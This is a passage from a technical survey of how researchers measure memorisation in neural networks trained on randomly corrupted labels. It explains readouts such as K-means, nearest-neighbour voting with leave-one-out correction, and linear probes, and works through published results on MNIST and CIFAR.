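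He and colleagues also report that the ratio fell steadily from the first pass through the training data onwards. Since it was almost zero before training on MNIST, it must have risen at the start of that pass. It also fell as the training set grew, on both test and training images. They suggest that more data leads the network to divide the space more finely, enough to outweigh the extra coincidences among more images.

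The differences between layers fit even less well with the idea that unique codes are stored examples. In CIFAR-10 networks with five hidden layers of 40 units, He and colleagues found that the first layer's ratio was almost always zero, yet its codes gave relatively poor readout accuracy. In later layers, more images shared codes and readout accuracy rose, until the last layer alone was about as accurate as all the layers together. Images of the same class fell into fewer regions, which He and colleagues think helps the network generalise. Joining layers can only lower the ratio, because an added unit can split regions but not merge them, so the near-zero ratio of a whole network may come entirely from its first layer.

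After neural collapse, a network that has memorised its labels could have a high ratio at the last layer, because images with nearly identical activations often have the same units on.

Experiments that vary the amount of memorisation are more direct. He et al. gave random labels to 10%, 20% or 30% of the MNIST training images. They report that the codes remained mostly unique and grouped by class, but that both properties weakened somewhat. Weaker uniqueness means that more inputs shared a code, even though the networks had more wrong labels to fit.

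Hanin and Rolnick counted regions along lines through the input space of a network with three hidden layers of 32 units each, again trained on MNIST with some of the labels randomised. Their theory predicts that such a line crosses about as many regions as the network has units, which is 96 here. The count stayed near 96 throughout training and rose only slightly as the network memorised more labels.

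In larger networks the direction of the effect depends on the architecture. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 until they fitted every label, with different shares of the labels randomised. They counted the regions along 1,024 closed paths, each joining slightly shifted copies of a training image. A ResNet18 trained on fully random labels had more regions on practically every path than one trained on clean labels, while a VGG8 trained on random labels had fewer on practically every path than its clean-label counterpart. Random labels made the output deviate more from a straight line along the paths in both architectures, so memorisation did change the functions, but the number of regions did not reliably show how.

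The regions close to the training images also change over time. He and colleagues proposed that they shrink during training, while distant regions change little. In support, they found a ratio above 0.8 for random points drawn from a ball of radius 1, far higher than for real digits. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the random points lie much closer together than the images do and would share more codes in any case. A digit drawn with 100 fully white pixels is at distance 10 from the origin, whereas the random points are all within distance 1.

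Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, followed training for longer and found that the shrinking reverses. They placed a small frame of points around each image and counted the units that were on for some of the points and off for others. In most runs the count fell, rose until the network had fitted its training set, and later fell again as the boundaries where units switch on or off moved away from the images and towards the places where the predicted class changes. When they trained on more randomly labelled MNIST images, the rise lasted longer and the final fall came later. The crowding of boundaries around training images is therefore somewhat connected to memorisation, but a network can fit all its labels both at peak crowding and after the crowding has eased. The pattern also depends on the training method. Batch normalisation, which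 rescales activations during training, weakened or removed the final fall. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) partly explains this fall by showing that, under certain assumptions, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits the density of regions late in training.

### K-means and the naming of clusters

The readout accuracies of He and colleagues show how the codes are arranged, which a count of distinct codes cannot do. K-means is the strictest of their three readouts because it forms its clusters without labels, so a wrong training label can influence the clusters only through the network's weights. With on-off codes, each cluster's centre lists the fraction of the cluster's images for which each unit is on.

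K-means also has very little capacity to memorise. If it divided 60,000 images with random labels from ten classes into ten equal clusters, the most common label in each cluster would cover only about 10.6% of its images. An accuracy of 95% on the training codes must therefore reflect how the network arranges the images, though neural collapse may fully explain that arrangement.

K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so the researcher has to decide which class each cluster stands for. Suppose there are three classes of 100 images each, and K-means distributes them as follows.

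| Cluster | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 5 | 75 |
| C | 0 | 60 | 95 | 155 |

Majority labelling, the rule applied earlier to the six codes, assigns clusters A and B to class 1 and cluster C to class 3. This labels 60 + 40 + 95 = 195 of the 300 images correctly, or 65%. No cluster is assigned to class 2, so every image in that class counts as an error.

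One-to-one matching allows each class only one cluster and chooses the assignment with the most correct images. Here A becomes class 1, B class 2 and C class 3, which gives 60 + 30 + 95 = 185 correct images, or 61.7%. If N_jk is the number of images of class k in cluster j, and n is the number of images, the two scores are

majority accuracy (purity) = (1/n) Σⱼ maxₖ N_jk

matched accuracy = (1/n) max over π Σⱼ N_jπ(j)

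where π runs over all one-to-one assignments of clusters to classes. With ten classes there are 3,628,800 assignments, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds the best one without trying them all. Purity is never lower than matched accuracy, because it chooses the best class for each cluster without restriction.

Purity and one-to-one matching can give very different scores when there are many clusters. If every image is its own cluster, purity is 100%, whatever the codes look like. *Deep Image Category Discovery using a Transferred Similarity Function* (2016) specifies that images in surplus clusters count as errors under one-to-one matching. With 300 single-image clusters and three classes, only three images, or 1%, would then be correct. A purity score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of clusters.

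*A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Clustering* (2022) gives one-to-one matching as the standard definition of clustering accuracy, but usage varies even within a single paper. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) uses matching when the numbers of clusters and classes agree, and majority labelling for one of the models it covers. Some researchers add a score that needs no naming of clusters, normalised mutual information:

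NMI = 2 I(Y; C) / (H(Y) + H(C))

Here Y is the class, C the cluster, H the uncertainty about each, and I the amount by which knowing the cluster reduces the uncertainty about the class. In the example, NMI is 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. NMI does not fully correct for surplus clusters, since 300 single-image clusters would still score 0.32.

*Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) sets out a repeatable procedure in which a researcher runs K-means from ten starts, keeps the run whose codes lie closest to their centres, matches clusters to classes one to one, and reports NMI as a cross-check. To score new images, the researcher should match clusters to classes using the training codes and keep that matching for the test codes, so that the test labels do not affect it.

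### Checking the published accuracies

For the convolutional networks trained on MNIST, He and colleagues report the following accuracies on the on-off codes. The last column gives K-NN's lead over K-means in percentage points, with the largest lead first.

| Network | K-NN | K-means | K-NN's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-28 | 98.59% | 69.87% | 28.72 |
| ResNeXt-26 | 99.24% | 98.31% | 0.93 |
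| ResNet-18 | 99.32% | 98.96% | 0.36 |
| ResNet-34 | 99.49% | 99.66% | −0.17 |
| VGG-18 | 99.33% | 99.95% | −0.62 |

The two readouts diverge widely on DenseNet-28. K-NN can classify an image correctly if a few nearby codes have the right label, but K-means works well only if each class forms one compact group. If two digits fall into one cluster while another digit is split between two, nearly all images may still have neighbours of their own class, but K-means accuracy falls by about 10 percentage points. Three such mergers would produce a score near 70%. They could reflect the shape of the classes or an unlucky choice of starting centres, and He and colleagues do not mention running K-means again from different starting centres.

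On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues fitted logistic regression to the codes of four convolutional networks. Its accuracy ranged from 88.76% to 92.19%, close to the networks' own test accuracies of 90.42% to 91.43%. For VGG-19, the regression was slightly more accurate than the network. On-off codes evidently retain most of the class information in a form that a linear rule can use.

The K-means figures are less certain because He and colleagues describe ambiguously how they assigned classes to clusters. They set K to the number of classes, compute an accuracy for every pair of a cluster and a label, and report the highest. They count 90 pairs, although ten clusters and ten labels make 100. Taken literally, this procedure might give the accuracy of the single best cluster. In the example above, that is cluster A, with 60 of 70 images correct, or 85.7%. They may equally have meant majority labelling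 or one-to-one matching, which give 65% and 61.7% in the same example. The choice matters little for a network whose classes form ten clean clusters, but it could change the DenseNet-28 figure considerably.

The results for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 are inconsistent. In the experiment on width, He and colleagues say that K-means accuracy rose to around 70% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, while K-NN and logistic regression reached around 50% on CIFAR-10, similar to the networks themselves. In the experiment on training-set size, they report 20% to 40% for K-means and at most 45% for the other two. The second experiment used narrower networks, with at most 80 units per layer instead of 200, but this hardly explains a drop of 30 points in one readout and about 5 in the others. K-means forms its clusters without labels, so it would also be strange for it to beat both supervised readouts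 and the network by 20 points. The most likely explanation is that the 70% applies only to MNIST, where K-NN and logistic regression exceeded 90%.

He and colleagues also don't say whether their MNIST table covers training or test images, though they mark the accuracies in their plots as test accuracies. On the 10,000 test images, 99.95% for VGG-18 would mean five errors, against 67 for K-NN, which would be remarkable for clusters formed without labels. On the 60,000 training images, it would mean 30 errors, which would be unsurprising given neural collapse. Their code is public, so rerunning it and printing the table of clusters against classes for each split should settle both which images they used and the labelling rule.

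## Nearest-neighbour readouts, layer by layer

Unlike K-means, a K-NN readout does not need each class to form one compact group. This flexibility also lets it reproduce its stored labels, so its accuracy depends heavily on the size of K and on whether an image counts as one of its own neighbours.

### The procedure

The researcher stores one layer's training codes with their labels, then classifies each image by a vote of its K nearest neighbours. Repeating this at every layer, with a new store each time, gives a curve of accuracy against depth. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, also searched for neighbours at every layer, but to judge how far to trust a prediction. They treated the training data as weak support for the network's prediction if many of the new image's neighbours had different labels.

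Readout placement and tied distances can both shift the accuracy curve. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) placed a readout after every operation in their networks and found higher accuracy just before each ReLU than just after it. A curve that mixes the two positions zigzags as a result. *Nearest Neighbors*, in the user guide for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, warns that if the last neighbour counted and the next one are equally far away but have different labels, the result depends on the order of the training data. Such ties are rare with real-valued codes but common with on-off codes, because Hamming distances are whole numbers.

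### When an image votes for itself

If an image can count as its own neighbour, K = 1 always returns its own stored label. A larger K reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For example, if there are ten classes and the labels are random and unrelated to how the layer arranges the images, then with K = 30 an image's own label gets one vote from the image itself and an average of 2.9 from the other 29 neighbours, or 3.9 in total. Every other label averages 2.9. The image's own label therefore wins about 20% of the time instead of 10%. Test images don't get this extra vote and score 10%, so the network appears to have a memorisation gap of 10 points even though it has memorised nothing.

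The remedy is to leave each training image out of its own vote. In scikit-learn this takes one line: scikit-learn's *KNeighborsClassifier* excludes self-votes if the user calls `score(None, y)` instead of passing the training codes back in. For K-NN regression, which averages the neighbours' values instead of counting votes, Kanagawa (2024), in *Fast Computation of Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for k-NN Regression*, proved that there is an exact correction, provided that ties are handled suitably:

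leave-one-out error with K neighbours = ((K + 1)/K)² × training error with K + 1 neighbours

Here "error" means mean squared error. If m is the average over the K true neighbours, including the image's own value y changes the prediction from m to (y + Km)/(K + 1), which multiplies the residual y − m by K/(K + 1). This makes the squared error too small by a factor of 4 at K = 1, but only by a factor of about 1.07 at K = 30. The formula also applies to vote shares, which are averages of zeros and ones, but not to the accuracy of the winning label.

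Leaving an image out of the vote does not remove its influence on the network. If a network has fitted random labels and its last layer has collapsed, each training code is surrounded by others with the same random label, so the leave-one-out score is close to 100%. The neighbours' random labels carry no information about the image's own label unless training has moved the codes according to those labels. A score clearly above chance therefore can't come from the readout's own capacity.

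### How K changes the verdict

In the ten-class example at corruption degree 40%, 64% of the given labels are correct and each of the nine wrong labels covers 4% of a class. Suppose a layer sorts all images perfectly by true class, regardless of their given labels, and the readout stores the given labels. If the neighbours' labels are independent and ties are broken at random, the expected scores are as follows.

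| K | New images, true labels | Training images, given labels, own code left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 42% |
| 3 | 78% | 51% |
| 5 | 91% | 59% |
| 10 | 99% | 63% |
| 30 | nearly 100% | 64% |

The codes are the same in every row. With K = 1, the readout copies one stored label, which is wrong 36% of the time. With K = 30, about 19 votes go to the true class and about one to each of the others, so a wrong label almost never wins. A researcher who used K = 1 and counted each training image as its own neighbour would find 100% accuracy on the given training labels and 64% on the test images, and might conclude that this layer had memorised the wrong labels. Storing the true labels avoids this problem, but the readout then no longer shows whether the layer follows the given labels.

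The results in the table are consistent with theory. For two classes, *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels* (2016) proves that K-NN approaches the best possible accuracy as fast with symmetrically flipped labels as with clean ones, whereas a single neighbour never reaches that accuracy. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, reach a similar conclusion for K-NN under conditions that let the chance of a wrong label depend on the example. In *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* (2020), Bahri, Jiang and Gupta use this robustness to detect mislabelled training examples by comparing each example's label with those of its neighbours.

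A large K can also hide memorisation. With 10,000 training images, about 40 deer are labelled "frog". Suppose a layer maps these 40 to a tight cluster surrounded by other deer. Each has 39 neighbours labelled "frog", so K = 30 returns "frog". With K = 200, the other 161 votes come from the surrounding deer, about 107 of which are labelled "deer", so the readout returns "deer". K therefore limits how small a group the readout can detect.

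Baldock and colleagues compared K = 3, 10 and 30 on a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10 and found differences no larger than those between training runs. They used the ordinary labels, where nearly every neighbour's label is correct, so their result doesn't justify choosing K freely when many of the stored labels are wrong.

### Does a network behave like K-NN?

Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro used K-NN to ask how networks can memorise and generalise at the same time. They trained a small fully connected network, the older convolutional network LeNet and a much deeper Wide ResNet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the last hidden layer they fitted K-NN with K = 30, logistic regression and a support vector machine, which is another linear classifier. They compared each readout with the network in two ways. One was the share of images on which both gave the same answer. The other was the Kullback–Leibler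 divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the readout's probability for class i, which for K-NN is the share of votes, and qᵢ is the network's probability. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

All the readouts were about as accurate as the networks on test images, and K-NN almost always gave the same answer as the deepest network. Some agreement is unavoidable, since two classifiers that are each 96% accurate must agree on at least 92% of images. On CIFAR-100, where networks make far more mistakes, near-complete agreement means K-NN usually makes the same mistakes as the network. Cohen and colleagues concluded that a network learns a new way of measuring distance between images and then classifies roughly by nearest neighbours.

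With random labels, however, the divergence on training images matched that on test images until the network first reached 100% training accuracy. The training value then fell towards zero, while the test value rose and levelled off. This split was clearest for K-NN and inconsistent for the linear readouts. Cohen and colleagues also produced it with true labels, by training the Wide ResNet on part of the data without augmentation or weight decay. On CIFAR-100 the split began slightly earlier, at about 90% training accuracy. They suggest using it as a warning sign of overfitting.

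It is a plausible sign, but the divergence depends on confidence as well as disagreement. If 27 of 30 neighbours vote "cat" and three vote "dog", while the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and "dog" 0.01, both predict "cat", yet the divergence is 0.14. If the network's probability for "dog" fell to 0.0001, the divergence would rise to 0.60, though both would still predict "cat". Attri and Guth found that networks trained on random labels grow more confident on unseen images, so part of the rise in the test value may come from confidence. The share of images on which the two predictions match is easier to interpret.

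Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, object to the comparison itself. Training data and settings completely determine a K-NN classifier, so two copies always agree. To see whether networks are equally reproducible, they trained four on CIFAR-10: two VGG11s with different starting weights, a VGG13 and a ResNet32. They trained each once with true labels and once with random ones, and every network fitted its training set completely. They then trained an image generator on the same photographs and searched for generated images that one network assigned most strongly to each class. They gave those images to the other networks and averaged the divergence between the outputs.

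Gu and Tresp summarise their results as showing that networks have many ways to memorise but only one way to learn. The networks trained on true labels responded almost identically. Those trained on random labels responded very differently from one another, even when only their starting weights had changed, and the differences grew with the share of random labels.

Like Attri and Guth's experiment, this counts against K-NN on any fixed set of codes. It does not rule out Cohen and colleagues' proposal, because each network produces its own codes. Two networks could both classify by nearest neighbours and still disagree if they place the same image next to different neighbours. But Cohen and colleagues' own results count against the proposal for random labels, since the networks stopped behaving like K-NN on new images once they had fitted the training set.

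### Where wrong labels start to show

Cohen and colleagues also fitted their readouts at every layer of the trained Wide ResNet. With true labels, test accuracy improved gradually with depth. With random labels, the readouts could fit the training labels only in the last layers. Cohen and colleagues do not mention excluding self-votes. Counting self-votes would by itself give a training accuracy of about 20% in the early layers at K = 30, but it could not produce the steep rise near the output.

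Baldock and colleagues observed the change in individual images, using VGG16 and CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised. In the early and middle layers, K-NN increasingly assigned the mislabelled images to their original classes. In later layers, it switched to the wrong labels they had been given. The network followed the same sequence during training, first assigning these images to their original classes and later learning the random labels. Baldock and colleagues also give each image a difficulty score, called the prediction depth, based on the layer from which the K-NN prediction consistently matches the network's final answer.

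Late clustering can also occur when all the labels are correct. Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 to separate 4,096 correctly labelled images of horses and deer, using a loss that did not reward confidence and very small steps computed from the whole training set. K-NN classified the training images accurately only in the very last layers, and accuracy on new images was little better than with an untrained network. When training accuracy rises only in late layers, the network seems to have found few shared patterns, either because the labels contain none or because the training method failed to find them.

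Such curves show only that the codes become visibly grouped by given label late in the network. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) infers from them that only the last layers memorise, but earlier layers may already carry the differences between images that later layers turn into groups. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) fitted readouts to language models trained on text classification with some labels changed, and found that the layer at which the changed label became easier to predict than the original one differed widely between tasks.

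### Benign memorisation

The experiment by Anagnostidis and colleagues, introduced earlier, shows most clearly that a network can fit random labels and still group images by content. They call memorisation benign if the readout does better on the trained network than on the untrained one, and malign otherwise. When their networks memorised random labels, the memorisation was malign if they were trained on the plain images and benign if they were trained on augmented images, which had been cropped, recoloured, flipped and blended.

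In each network, an encoder, usually a ResNet-18 without its output layer, produces the code. A projector with a single hidden layer of 65,536 units then turns the code into class scores. The nearest-neighbour readout, with K = 20, stores the true labels of the training images, so the random labels can affect its accuracy only through the codes.

Without augmentation, K-NN accuracy on the true test labels changed with depth as follows.

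| Layer | Untrained | After fitting random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, stage 1 | 36.9% | 34.3% |
| Encoder, stage 2 | 36.4% | 33.5% |
| Encoder, stage 3 | 36.5% | 30.4% |
| Encoder, stage 4 | 36.2% | 14.9% |
| Final code of the encoder | 40.2% | 12.4% |
| Projector, hidden layer | 38.4% | 10.5% |
| Output | 24.2% | 10.5% |

Training on random labels did not improve any layer over the untrained network, and the early layers only kept most of what random weights already provide. Without the untrained column for comparison, the right-hand column would suggest that the early layers learn general features and the later layers memorise. K-NN also overstates the damage to the final code, where a linear readout still reached 29.8%, compared with 43.8% on the untrained network.

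With augmentation, the result held across datasets and architectures, as the next table shows for the final code.

| Dataset and encoder | Random labels | Random labels, augmented | Untrained | True labels, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 12.4% | 76.2% | 40.6% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 15.0% | 71.9% | 44.3% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 5.0% | 42.7% | 16.6% | 68.2% |
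| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 2.4% | 33.4% | 4.6% | 46.6% |

Learning was slow. For about 3,000 passes through the data, neither the training loss nor the readout's accuracy improved, and then both improved quickly.

To find out where the augmented network stored its random labels, Anagnostidis and colleagues fitted two K-NN readouts at each layer, one using the true training labels and one using the random labels. Throughout the encoder, the true-label readout was more accurate than the untrained network's, while the random-label readout did no better than guessing. In the projector, accuracy on the true labels collapsed and accuracy on the random labels rose steeply. They conclude that the encoder learns useful features while memorisation happens in the projector.

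The architecture encourages this division of labour between encoder and projector. ResNet-18's final code has 512 activations, so the projector has about 34 million weights, roughly three times as many as the encoder. With too narrow a projector, the network failed to fit the random labels, at least within the computing budget. The projector returns every random label correctly from the encoder's code alone, so the code must distinguish the training images from one another. K-NN still scores at chance on the random labels because the code does not place images with the same random label near each other.

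### Why augmentation changes the codes

Anagnostidis and colleagues explain the effect by the network's capacity, which they define as the largest number of examples that gradient descent can fit within a fixed number of steps, whatever their labels. A ResNet-18 has enough capacity to fit CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. With B versions of each image, there are 50,000 × B examples to fit. When the researchers gave every version its own random label, the labels became harder to fit as B grew, and eventually the network could not fit them in 980,000 steps.

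In ordinary augmentation, all versions of an image share one label, so the network has the easier option of giving them similar codes and storing one label per image. As B increased under this rule, K-NN accuracy on the true labels rose above the untrained network's and then levelled off.

The training loss also rewards this solution. For one image x with label y and versions T₁x to T_Bx, the squared error splits exactly into two parts:

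(1/B) Σₐ ‖f(Tₐx) − y‖² = (1/2B²) Σₐ Σ_b ‖f(Tₐx) − f(T_bx)‖² + ‖y − f̄(x)‖²

Here f is the network's output and f̄(x) is its average over the versions. The first term on the right falls whenever the outputs for different versions of an image come closer together. It contains no label, so it trains the network in the same way whether y is correct or random. Methods that train image encoders without labels use a similar term.

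To measure how the codes changed, Anagnostidis and colleagues divided the average distance between the codes of two versions of an image by the average distance between those of different images. The ratio was 0.867 in the untrained network, 0.989 after training on random labels without augmentation, and 0.680 after training on random labels with augmentation. Training on true labels with augmentation gave almost the same value, 0.691. Crops and colour changes rarely alter what a photograph shows, so a network that ignores them must rely more on shape and content, which also helps to group images by class. The 76.2% therefore reflects knowledge that people put into the choice of augmentations, not information from the random labels.

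Anagnostidis and colleagues tested whether it is enough for the augmented versions of an image to share a label. For each of 1,000 images, they replaced the augmented versions with 50 different photographs of the same true class, all with the same random label. K-NN accuracy was 12.4%, no better than without augmentation, while ordinary augmentation of 1,000 randomly labelled images gave 54.7%. They take this to mean that the versions must closely resemble one another. But there are only 50,000 photographs, and a ResNet-18 can memorise that many one by one, so by the capacity argument the experiment should fail even if the versions don't need to be similar. Using many more photographs per image would separate the two explanations.

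### Near-duplicates in the test set

K-NN is unusually sensitive to test images that also appear, slightly altered, in the training set. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) used K-NN to find many such duplicates in the CIFAR datasets. They trained a small network, found the nearest training code for each test image, and inspected the pairs by eye in order of distance until 20 in a row were clearly different. Of the 10,000 test images in each dataset, 286 in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100 had a duplicate in the training set. Most showed the same photograph shifted, rescaled or with its colours changed. Including duplicates within the test sets, 3.25% of CIFAR-10 test images and about 10% of CIFAR-100 test images had a duplicate.

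A ResNet-110 misclassified 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test set but none of the duplicated images in it. On CIFAR-100, it misclassified 26.1% of the test set and 2.9% of the duplicates. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new photographs, the average error of six networks rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100, but the ranking of the networks hardly changed. *Training on test data* (2019) found the same problem in Fashion-MNIST and removed 5.98% of its test images as near-duplicates.

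The effect of duplicates on a readout depends on K and the stored labels. With K = 1 and true labels, the 286 duplicates could lift a readout that otherwise guesses from 10% to 12.6% on CIFAR-10. This gain is as large as the entire margin above chance in Anagnostidis and colleagues' 12.4%, but with K = 20 a duplicate has only one vote in twenty and explains much less of that margin. If some stored labels are corrupted, duplicates can instead lower the score, because a test image takes the wrong label from its mislabelled duplicate. Scoring the readout on ciFAIR, Barz and Denzler's corrected test sets, removes the problem.

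They did not look for duplicates within the training set. Duplicates can inflate leave-one-out scores on true labels, because an image's duplicate may remain in the store when the image itself is left out. Random labels avoid this problem because each copy has its own random label.

### Distances between long codes

Codes often have hundreds or thousands of activations, and in so many dimensions the distances between points can become nearly equal. If two points have d independent coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution, the distance between them is typically about √(2d), with a standard deviation of about 1. That standard deviation is around 40% of the average distance in 3 dimensions, but only 4% in 300 dimensions, where nearly all distances lie close to 24.5. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this case and points out that a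 little noise can then change which points are nearest. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds the same narrowing for uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data.

Some points also become hubs, which appear among the nearest neighbours of very many other points, while some points never appear as neighbours. *GICDM* (2026) measured this in the codes of several image encoders. In the least affected case, ImageNet photographs encoded by DINOv2, the most frequent 1% of points appeared in lists of five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as the average point, and 10% never appeared. A wrong label on a hub can therefore cause the readout to misclassify many images, while a wrong label on a point that never appears affects no other image's result.

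K-NN still classifies well on many networks, as the results above show. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) gives a likely reason: real data often vary in far fewer independent directions than they have coordinates, which greatly reduces the narrowing. But the number of these directions can differ between layers, and so can the length of the code. In the ResNet-18 that Anagnostidis and colleagues used, the code has 65,536 activations after the first stage and 512 at the end of the encoder. In the untrained network, accuracy rose from 36.2% after the fourth stage to 40.2% at the final code, although the only operation between them is average pooling, which has no weights to train. A change of a few points between layers can thus come from the shape of the code alone. The simplest way to allow for this is to compare each layer with the same layer of an untrained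 network.

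## Linear readouts of networks trained on wrong labels

A K-NN readout uses a few stored codes at a time, whereas a linear readout uses all the training codes to set one list of weights per class. In the 2018 revision of their paper, Alain and Bengio, who introduced linear readouts, recall that very large models can fit random labels on ImageNet and warn that in such a situation "the probe measurements would be entirely meaningless". Ketha and Ramaswamy interpret this as a claim about networks that have memorised wrong labels and present their own results as evidence against it.

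However, Alain and Bengio's warning was about the readout. With a million activations and a thousand classes, a linear readout has a billion weights, while ImageNet has only about a million training images. Such a readout could fit any labels, whatever the network had learned, so they recommended fitting it to fewer activations. Their warning leaves open what a better-controlled readout would show in a network trained on wrong labels.

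### Fitting and scoring a logistic regression

The researcher first standardises the codes by subtracting each activation's mean over the training codes and dividing by its standard deviation. Test codes get the same means and standard deviations. This step matters because the fit includes a penalty on large weights, and a unit with a small range needs large weights to have any influence. Fitting then means minimising

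−(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | zᵢ) + β Σ w²

where zᵢ is the standardised code of image i, yᵢ is its label, p is the softmax probability, the second sum runs over all the weights w, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The problem is convex, so it has no false minima in which the fit could get stuck. Alain and Bengio also allow early stopping, which ends the fit when the error on a validation set stops falling and has a similar effect to a penalty.

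The choice of β matters most when some labels are wrong. *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness Against Label Noise* (2022) analyses a linear readout that minimises squared error instead, because its best weights have an exact formula:

W = (FᵀF + βI)⁻¹ FᵀY

Here F has one code per row, Y has a one in each image's row under its given label, and I is the identity matrix. If the squared coordinates of the codes along a direction add up to λ, the penalty multiplies the readout's weight in that direction by λ/(λ + β). With β = 100, a direction with λ = 10,000 keeps 99% of its weight and one with λ = 1 keeps 1%. Differences between whole classes tend to lie along a few directions with large λ, whereas separating one mislabelled image from its neighbours often requires directions with small λ. A penalty of the right size therefore stops the readout from fitting wrong labels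 while preserving most of its ability to recognise classes.

The researcher tries several values of β and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy on validation images. These should be images that the network did not train on, since otherwise the choice may favour a readout that reproduces memorised labels. Their labels need not be clean. If a readout has accuracy a on the true labels of new images, its expected accuracy on labels with corruption degree p and C classes is

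(1 − p)a + p/C

which rises with a, so both sets of labels favour the same β. Corrupted labels do make the differences smaller. At a corruption degree of 80% with ten classes, readouts with true accuracies of 80% and 70% would score 24% and 22%, so the validation set has to be large.

The final score comes from test images that played no part in choosing β, the layer or the kind of readout.

### Networks that had fitted wrong labels, read with true ones

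*Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes* (Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk, 2019) used linear readouts to compare untrained networks, normally trained networks and networks trained with 40% of the labels randomised. On MNIST and ten ImageNet classes, training made the classes easier to separate linearly on held-out images.

They also fitted linear readouts that predict simple measurements of an image instead of its class. In a network with six hidden layers, a readout of the first layer predicted the area of an MNIST digit equally well however many labels they had randomised. Random labels reduced the accuracy more in deeper layers. The network could thus build its response to wrong labels on early features that those labels hardly affect.

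A numerically unstable readout can exaggerate the benefit of training. One comparison used linear readouts of Inception v3 to predict the share of cyan pixels in photographs of textures. The mean squared error was 0.070 after the network was trained on the photographs with true labels, 0.032 after training with entirely random labels, and about 200,000 without training. Because the share lies between 0 and 1, always predicting its average would have given a far smaller error than the untrained network's readout. That readout failed numerically, so its error doesn't show that random weights lose the colour of an image.

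In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested more kinds of network and of wrong label. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until the networks fitted nearly all the noisy labels, then trained a linear readout using true labels for 10% of the data. At most noise levels, readouts from convolutional networks and ResNets were more accurate than readouts from fully connected networks. The readout from a fully connected network was sometimes less accurate than the network itself.

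Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how well an architecture suits the task. To test this, they added a pink pixel to the CIFAR-10 images and made its position the true label. Fully connected networks learn this task from far fewer examples than convolutional ones, and readouts of their codes were now better than readouts of the convolutional networks' codes. In an extreme case, every training label was the ordinary image class and so gave no information about the pixel. A readout of a fully connected network still predicted the pixel's position correctly in 99.65% of test images, against 10.15% for a convolutional network. Both networks were trained with DivideMix, which treats suspicious labels as missing.

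A large gap in accuracy between the readout and the network can arise without memorisation. In another experiment with DivideMix, Li and colleagues changed 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels to the next class in the list. A ResNet-18 then classified 0.2% of test images correctly, while a linear readout fitted with true labels reached 76.1%. Because most images of each class had the next class's label, a network that learned the classes perfectly and followed the majority would label nearly every test image wrongly, and the readout only had to match each class to its correct label.

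Redrawing labels uniformly at random avoids this problem, because the true label remains the most common one in every class at any corruption degree below 100%. But a readout fitted with true labels still has an advantage over the network. Ketha and Ramaswamy removed this advantage by fitting their readout to the same wrong labels the network was trained on.

### A readout built from class subspaces

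Their readout works on one layer at a time:

1. Collect the codes of all training images that share a given label, right or wrong.
2. Add the negative of each code, so that the collection is centred on zero.
3. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the codes vary most, and keep enough directions to cover 99% of the variance. They span a flat subspace through zero.
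4. Repeat this for every class.
5. Project a new code onto each subspace, measure the angle between the code and its projection, and choose the class with the smallest angle.

Suppose a layer has three units, the "cat" subspace contains all codes of the form (x, y, 0), and the "dog" subspace contains all codes of the form (0, 0, z). The code (2, 1, 1) projects to (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Its angles to these projections are 24 and 66 degrees, so the readout gives "cat".

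Ketha and Ramaswamy tested eight combinations of network and dataset at corruption degrees of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The fully connected networks had four hidden layers, with 128, 512, 2,048 and 2,048 units. The others were a small convolutional network, AlexNet and ResNet-18. They trained each network until it fitted 99% to 100% of its labels, or for 500 passes through the data, and averaged the results over three runs. They left out dropout, batch normalisation and early stopping, which can all reduce overfitting, so their ResNet-18 reached only 80% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set even with clean labels.

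With ten classes, a corruption degree of 80% makes 72% of the labels wrong. The fully connected MNIST network trained on these labels classified 32% of test images correctly (34% in the paper's text), while the readout of its best layer classified 83% correctly.

The percentages in the paper's introduction are relative gains. A rise from 32.09% to 83.42% is a gain of 51.33 percentage points, which is 160% of 32.09%. A tiny improvement can look large as a relative gain when the network's own accuracy is low. The next table gives both measures at a corruption degree of 80%, along with the accuracy of the same kind of readout fitted to the true training labels.

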